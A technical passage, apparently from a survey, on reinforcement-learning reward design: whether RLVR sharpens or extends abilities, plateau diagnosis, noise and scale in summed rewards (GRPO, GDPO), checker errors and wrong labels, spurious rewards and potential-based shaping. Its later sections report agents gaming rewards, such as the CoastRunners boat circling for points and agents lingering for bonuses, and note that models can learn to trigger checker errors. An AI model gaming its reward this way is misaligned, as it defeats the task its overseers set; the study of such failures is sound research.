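A plateau might also mean that the model has no more existing abilities for training to strengthen. On this view, RLVR only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of k is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

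Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy, or pass@1, rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers, which suggests that the base models could have written those answers themselves. Loss of entropy was only part of the reason, because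 the trained model still solved fewer problems at large k when Yue and colleagues sampled it more randomly to match the base model's entropy.

These results do not show that the limits of the base model's abilities caused the plateaus. In a comparison of six algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Given 256 attempts, the base model could solve many problems that the trained models did not reliably solve in one.

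Critics question whether the decline in pass@k shows that the models learned nothing new. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that this prolonged training uncovered solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

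Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the decline to training on problems the model can already solve. A model that gets one answer in eight right is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256. The extra training can still narrow the policy and make the model worse at other problems. In their experiment, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When they updated the model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's.

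It is hard to prove that an ability is new, however. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, so training may have made a very rare solution common.

Work from the second half of 2026 has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) describes sharpening as the explanation the field has largely settled on. It also reports that one small model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed the same across 13 points during training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on the task. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, pass@1 most often rose while pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from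 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer methods per question than the base model, 2.66 on average against 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model could not have used that method. Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@k can rise or fall when a model changes only how often it chooses each of its existing strategies, so neither a rise nor a fall shows whether the model has learned a new one.

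### Scaling curves and their ceilings

Researchers also try to predict where a run will level off. Khatri and colleagues use the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computation spent, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, a run has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. They fitted this curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

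The ceiling A changed even when the reward stayed the same. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches and a higher limit on answer length also raised the ceiling, although both slowed progress at first. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence about what a model can learn from that reward. The effects also depend on the rest of the training setup, since more precise arithmetic made little difference to the same model once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their improvements.

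It remains unsettled whether there is a visible ceiling at all. Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its model Muse Spark grew with the logarithm of the number of training steps, a pattern with no built-in limit. Cheng and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve and a curve with a ceiling to two runs, and both curves matched the early data almost perfectly. When they roughly doubled the computation, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened as the curve with a ceiling predicted. A close fit to early scores therefore may not be enough to tell whether a run is about to level off.

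### Telling the causes apart

Since a flat score is compatible with all of these causes, a designer needs further measurements to distinguish them.

| Possible cause | What to measure | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | Reward variance within groups | Most groups have no variance, and many problems remain unsolved |
| Length or turn limit | Share of attempts that reach the limit | The share is high, and a higher limit restores progress |
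| Loss of variety | Entropy, and the number of different correct methods | Both fall, and preserving variety improves the score |
| Ray interference | Score on each subtask | Some subtasks are finished and others near zero, but a stuck one improves when trained alone |
| Limit of the base model | Trained model's pass@1 and base model's pass@k at large k | The two are nearly equal |
| Omitted attribute | Training reward and a separate check of the task metric | The reward rises or is near its maximum while the metric stays flat or falls |

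The length limit is worth checking first because it can cause several of the other symptoms. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The answers had grown until they reached the maximum length, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95% to 1%. Nearly every answer then failed, so most groups had no reward variance. Someone who looked only at the variance might have blamed the difficulty of the problems or the binary reward.

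Reward variance alone cannot identify ray interference either. Rewards within a group barely vary when the agent has mastered a subtask and almost always succeeds, or when it has neglected one and almost always fails. Training the neglected subtask separately helps to show whether interference is holding it back. If it improves quickly from the same starting point, interference is the likely cause. If the agent still only fails, it first needs easier problems or partial credit.

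Low entropy needs a similar test. If pass@k holds steady at large k, the model may only have stopped making certain mistakes. If pass@k falls, the model no longer finds some solutions, and sampling more randomly shows whether it can still produce them.

An omitted attribute is the hardest cause to find, because reward variance and pass@k both rely on the training checker and so miss whatever it misses. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions themselves. For each school math problem that a model solved less than 5% of the time, they looked for at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. They found one for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so lucky guesses did not account for most of the successes at large k.

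## Random noise and clashing scales in a sum of reward terms

An agent can only learn from rewards that differ between attempts, but many of those differences may have nothing to do with what the agent did. These unrelated differences are noise in the most literal sense, and because of them the agent has to average over more attempts to find out which action is better. Adding terms to a reward can make this noise worse.

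### How extra terms add noise

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k terms:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

If the agent repeats an action in the same situation, R still varies because of chance events and the agent's own later actions. Its variance is

Var(R) = Σ wᵢ² Var(rᵢ) + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of terms. The covariance is positive if two terms tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent.

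To compare two actions, the agent can try each of them n times and look at the average rewards. If a single reward has variance σ², the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). For the true difference d to be z times as large as this error, the agent needs

n = 2z²σ² / d²

attempts per action. With d fixed, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the variance.

Suppose the better action earns 0.5 more on average, a single reward has a variance of 1, and z is 2. The agent needs 32 attempts per action. The designer then adds nine terms that are independent of the action and of each other, each with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1. The average difference is still 0.5, but the variance of the total reward is 10, so the agent needs 320 attempts per action. If it makes only 32, the worse action will look better in about 26% of comparisons, compared with about 2%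 without the added terms.

Correlations between terms can raise or lower the number of attempts needed. If every pair of the ten terms had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 55 and the agent would need 1,760 attempts. But if the reward had only the first term, adding a second with a correlation of −0.5 to it would leave the variance at 1 and require no more attempts.

Having many terms is not harmful in itself. If each of the nine independent terms also favored the better action by 0.5, the total difference would be 5, and four attempts per action would be enough. A designer therefore has to compare the information each term gives about the action with the noise it adds.

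A random reward term adds noise, but it can also change the average reward, and the two effects are easy to confuse. *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning* (Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani, 2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target. The reward was −1 on each step until the object reached the target and 0 afterward. The arm practically stopped learning when a bonus of +1 was added on more than half of the steps, chosen at random. But a random penalty of −1 improved the arm's success rate, which noise alone would not explain.

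The training method is a better explanation. It relabels some failed attempts as if the object's final position had been the target, and gives them a fixed reward of 0. A bonus on every step would raise the reward for failure from −1 to 0, the same as for a relabeled success. A penalty on every step would lower it to −2, doubling the gap between failure and relabeled success. Vargas and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

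### Terms on different scales

A reward term influences learning according to how much it varies, multiplied by its weight, regardless of how important the designer considers it. Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.01 points per token. If half its answers are correct, correctness has a variance of 0.25. If answer length has a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the length penalty has a standard deviation of 2 and a variance of 4. If length and correctness are independent, length accounts for 94% of the variance in the total reward.

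GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is about 2.06. A correct answer therefore has an advantage only 0.49 higher than a wrong one of the same length, compared with 2.0 if there were no length penalty. Being 200 tokens shorter raises the advantage by 0.97, so the model gains more from shortening an answer by that much than from getting it right. But a term that gave every answer 100 points would have no effect, because subtracting the group average removes it.

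Better weights help only for a while, because the variances of the reward terms change during training. For example, once nearly all answers are short, the length penalty varies little and correctness has more influence.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Summing rewards causes a further problem in GRPO. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates it with groups of two answers, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the answers have totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, using the sample standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GRPO therefore reinforces an answer that earns both rewards no more than an answer that earns one.

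Their method, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them up. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41. Finally, GDPO rescales the sums across the whole batch so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO does not preserve every difference. Suppose three answers all have a total reward of 1, with two earning only the first reward and one earning only the second. With equal weights, each answer's two advantages cancel exactly, so Liu and colleagues are wrong to write that GDPO also gives nonzero advantages in this case. The advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second.

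Normalizing each reward separately solves the problem of scale, since every reward that varies within a group ends up with the same variance. But if one term varies only through tiny random differences, GDPO enlarges them until they count as much as correctness, unless the designer gives the term a low weight.

In NVIDIA's experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 81% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the size of the gap between total rewards, but that version never learned the format. The different scales may be the reason, because without the division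 a one-point difference in format has little effect next to a difference of several points in correctness.

The results on mathematics, where the second reward was for answers of at most 4,000 tokens, were more mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.8% on the AIME 2024 exam before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. The model improved only in brevity, with GDPO reducing the share of answers over the limit from 92% to 7%.

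Changing the weights had little effect. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rewards' unequal difficulty, since a model can learn to write short answers much faster than correct ones. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

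Other developers have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent. But the evidence that GDPO is better than GRPO still comes mainly from NVIDIA, since adopting a method does not independently test it.

### Errors in a right-or-wrong reward

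A reward with a single term can be noisy too. In RLVR, the noise usually comes from a checker that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Let FPR be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. If it pays 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

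J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The average reward is therefore FPR for a wrong answer and FPR + J for a correct one. Subtracting the group average removes the shared FPR, so the difference the agent learns from is J times what it would be with a perfect checker. J is 1 if the checker makes no mistakes, 0 if it accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often.

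Checkers can have very different error rates on the same problems. In figures collected by Gupta and Joshi for MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

When J is lower, the agent needs more attempts to tell a better method from a worse one. Suppose one method solves a problem 60% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. With a perfect checker and z = 2, the agent needs 196 attempts with each method to tell them apart. If the checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, the difference in average reward shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, and the agent needs about 552 attempts with each. The number of attempts grows roughly as 1/J².

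If the designer knows both error rates, replacing each reward r with (r − FPR)/J corrects the average reward but does not remove the noise. With 40% errors in both directions, J is 0.2, so an accepted answer would earn 3 and a rejected one −2. Gupta and Joshi note that the correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. In the studies they review, such corrections added 1.2 to 6.7 points when the errors came from real checkers and reward models.

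### Training above, at and below J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether checker errors only slow learning or also change its outcome. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. In large groups, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the checker gives. In their simplest model, with one correct and one wrong answer, p changes at the rate

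dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate". With J = 0.5, for example, learning should take roughly twice as many updates as with a perfect checker but end in the same place.

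They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing the unit test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. Each result below averages five runs of 1,410 updates.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
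| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. It is much less certain that all runs with a positive J would reach the same accuracy, since training stopped while their accuracies were still far apart, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

The two runs with J = 0.3 show that the kind of error also matters. At this stage most of the model's answers are wrong, so a high false-positive rate means that most rewards go to wrong answers. If the checker makes only false negatives, rewards are rare but go only to correct answers, and dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges them. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, when the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them. Rad and colleagues cite this result as support for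 their finding, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

Outside language-model training, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found that false positives lowered the final score more than false negatives did. It studied agents rewarded by a model that compares images with instructions.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model changes the theory's prediction. The model then settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty's. A smaller J weakens the reward's pull, so final accuracy is lower however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues included one, and random errors lowered accuracy in their study by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, according to Gupta and Joshi. That study also trained for a fixed time and without clipping. Restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points in a short test,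 so noise may not explain the whole loss.

### Fresh errors and fixed wrong labels

Published studies seem to disagree about how much error RLVR can tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Zhu and Kang (2026) conclude the opposite in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

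The two studies tested different errors. When 40% of rewards are reversed, J is 0.2, so the theory predicts slow learning in the right direction. At 50%, J is zero, and the model learned nothing. A reversed reward also rewards every wrong answer equally, so it does not teach the model any particular one. A wrong entry in the answer key, such as 54 for 7 × 8, teaches the model that specific answer, and further training only reinforces the mistake.

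J can describe this case if calculated for the single question. The checker rejects every correct answer, so FNR is 1 and J equals −FPR. If the model sometimes answers 54, J is negative and training makes that answer more likely. If the model never answers 54, J is zero and every answer earns a reward of 0. Averaging J over the whole dataset hides these questions.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of wrong label with the language model Qwen3-4B-Base and 800 math problems. They replaced some of the correct labels either with text the model was unlikely to produce or with a wrong answer it had just given. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on six math benchmarks.

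| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy if the model never gives the wrong label | Accuracy if the model does give it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

In the first case, the wrong labels mostly waste data, and the 10% of problems with correct labels are enough for a large gain. In the second case, training with 90% wrong labels leaves the model worse than before.

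Yang and colleagues also found that wrong labels do little harm early in training. The model's most common answer becomes correct more often even on the mislabeled problems, because what it learns from the other problems carries over. Later, progress on the mislabeled problems falls behind. Yang and colleagues use this delay to repair the labels, replacing a label with the model's most common answer if that answer stays the same and its share keeps growing. With half of the labels wrong, this raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9% when the wrong labels were answers the model does give, and from 36.1% to 44.9% when they were not.

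Zhu and Kang used a set of supposedly wrong labels that an earlier study had collected from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they checked 20 of these labels by hand, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked a right answer wrong because it was in a different format. A fuller check with language models and manual review removed 16.4% of the set. Zhu and Kang then trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

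During this training, the average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels. The wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes, so it could easily reproduce them. When half of the labels were wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, including one that corrects for known error rates. None helped much, and all stayed 3 to 7 points below GRPO with correct labels.

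They found similar losses from human errors in the labels. They trained five models on 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries, once with the original labels, most of which were wrong, and once with corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels.

Rahman and colleagues also used fixed wrong labels, replacing correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, but reached a milder conclusion. In most settings, up to 30% wrong labels did little harm. Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, while Llama models and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles got worse at 50% and above. The Llama model's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so it apparently learned wrong answers almost as easily as correct ones.

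Part of the disagreement with Zhu and Kang is about what counts as little harm. In their experiments, 10% wrong labels lowered performance by 1.5 points on average, and 100% lowered it by 9.8. Someone looking for robustness could call the first drop small, while Zhu and Kang stress that every level of error reduced performance. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model could solve sometimes but not always, so it learned more from the remaining correct labels than it would have in an unfiltered set.

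Even with fresh errors, the harm depends on how they fall within a group. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong probably explain the difference. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and the checker reverses the whole group, every answer earns 1 and the advantages are still zero. If it reverses each verdict with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer earns a reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65, and the model learns from the checker's mistake.

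J also fails to predict some results with fresh errors. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4. Checker errors are also less random in practice than in these experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. A model can learn to trigger some checkers' errors, which can then do far more damage than expected from their initial rate.

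### Why random rewards improved some models

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random, regardless of the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. The gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 exam, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

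A random reward has a J of zero, however often it is given, because correct and wrong answers are equally likely to earn it. The average update should therefore also be zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, so random updates no longer cancel out and can strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

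*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing the effect to particular layers of the network. It argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

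Neither explanation is settled. Gupta and Joshi cite another study that found that the bias from clipping was too small for the model to learn from and that models outside the Qwen family improved. That study attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from wrong labels, which Zhu and Kang's results explain more easily. Some of those labels were actually correct, and the model learns the required answer format even from a wrong label. This explanation does not cover random rewards, which go to badly formatted answers just as often as to well-formatted ones. Zhu and Kang did test random labels, a different setup in which they replaced the answer key with arbitrary numbers. Accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model.

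The dispute affects how far other results in this field apply. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and many of them measured progress on MATH-500. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 may not show that it learned anything from the reward. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers also train with random rewards for comparison, include more than one family of models, and test on problems published after the model's training data ends.

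## Reward terms that can be earned without doing the task

Every term a designer adds to a reward becomes part of what the agent learns to maximize. If the agent can earn a term repeatedly without finishing the task, its best policy may be never to finish.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching an exit, which ends the attempt. To guide it there, the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every move that ends on a square next to the exit. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays next to the exit forever earns

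0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

compared with 1 for leaving at once. Even a short delay pays, since one more move beside the exit and then leaving earns 0.1 + 0.99, or 1.09. A time limit makes lingering less profitable, but 11 moves of it already earn more than leaving at once.

In general, a bonus of b per move is worth b / (1 − γ) if the agent collects it forever. With a reward of 1 for leaving, lingering is better whenever b exceeds 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the agent plan further ahead can therefore make lingering the better choice without changing the bonus.

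### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

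Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem using a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. An agent that goes back and forth then gains 1 per round trip, and without a discount or a time limit its total eventually exceeds anything it can earn by finishing.

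The best-known case is a boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players of the video game CoastRunners are supposed to finish a race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on this score, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

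Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat as a case of shaping, in which a reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy. But it needs a different repair from Randløv and Alstrøm's case, where they could remove the faulty term and still have a reward for reaching the goal. The CoastRunners score did not directly reward progress around the course, so removing the reward for targets would leave the agent little to learn from.

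### Agents that seek out noise

An added term can also make an agent seek noise in the literal sense. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, studied a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for observations it cannot yet predict. A separate network predicts what the agent will see after each action, and the bonus is the squared error of this prediction:

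bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent sees at step t, aₜ is its action, φ converts an image into a shorter list of numbers, and f predicts that list. The bonus is high in places the agent has rarely visited and fades as the predictions improve.

The bonus can solve the problem of waiting for a first success. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward only for reaching it. The agent never found the goal without the bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time when the bonus was added. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with the bonus as their only reward, and one version scored higher than random play in 75% of the games.

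In a random environment, however, the bonus does not fade. If a pixel turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. An agent that maximizes the bonus therefore seeks out whatever is most unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that keeps watching static on a television.

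Burda and colleagues tested the idea by adding a television to the maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent learned drastically more slowly, although in some long runs it still learned to reach the goal consistently. They had not noticed the problem in ordinary games and built this maze to demonstrate it.

This agent seeks noise but does not fit it, since random images contain no pattern to learn. The error in its reward is systematic in the sense used earlier, because the bonus consistently rewards randomness and the agent learns where to find it.

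One recent fix, from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of the size of the error. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the predictor's latest update, and the bonus is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error. If an update reduces the error for opening a door from 0.5 to 0.1, the bonus is log 5, or about 1.6. For the random pixel, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the bonus is 0. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing.

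They compared several bonuses in MountainCar, where a car must gather speed to get out of a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions of the task that the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the bonus rewards | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
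| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network's output (RND) | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The bonus for improvement lost the least, but it explored less than two of the others when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between runs. In a three-dimensional maze, it visited the most places in both noisy versions, while another method was slightly ahead in the version without noise.

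*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards improvement added up over the course of training, and tests this on a 30-by-30 grid where half of the cells show unpredictable images. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) bases its bonus on a learned representation of how situations follow one another in time. Its agent visited every part of a 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region in it.

Attraction to noise does not always hurt task performance much. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that received an RND bonus with one that learned to reach given goals without a bonus. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as the other agent, but noise lowered its success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other.

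### Potential-based shaping

The lingering agent, the bicycle and the boat all profited from going around in a cycle. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of added reward for which no cycle pays. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the discounted change in potential:

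F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains this shaping reward when it moves toward the goal and loses the same amount when it moves away. Klassen assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions in the row. A step forward still adds 2 to the total reward, but a step back now subtracts 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it would without shaping.

The general proof adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one:

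[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the last potential is 0, or if the attempt goes on forever and γᵀ shrinks to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence this amount, because its starting state is fixed before it acts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

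In the example with the exit, the designer could set the potential to 1 on the squares next to the exit and to 0 everywhere else. The agent then earns 0.99 for arriving on one of these squares, loses 0.01 for each further move that keeps it on them, and loses 1 for leaving through the exit. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to 0 whether it lingers forever or leaves, but it gets the reward for reaching the exit only if it leaves.

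*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces an early form of the result to work by Porteus in 1975 and mentions a 2012 extension to potentials that change over time. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Other terms can still be safe in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of less than 0.01 per move next to the exit isn't potential-based, but the agent still does best by leaving at once.

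The ideal potential is the optimal value V*(s), the return that the best policy would get from state s. With this potential, the best move has a value of 0 after shaping and every worse move has a negative value, so the agent can choose well by looking one move ahead. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, each move on a grid earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −12.5 for a square ten steps away.

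### What the guarantee leaves out

Preserving the best policy does not ensure that the agent finds it quickly. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, shows that this kind of shaping only changes the agent's initial guesses. The proof is about Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action in each state. After every move, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to an error. With shaping, this error is

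r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

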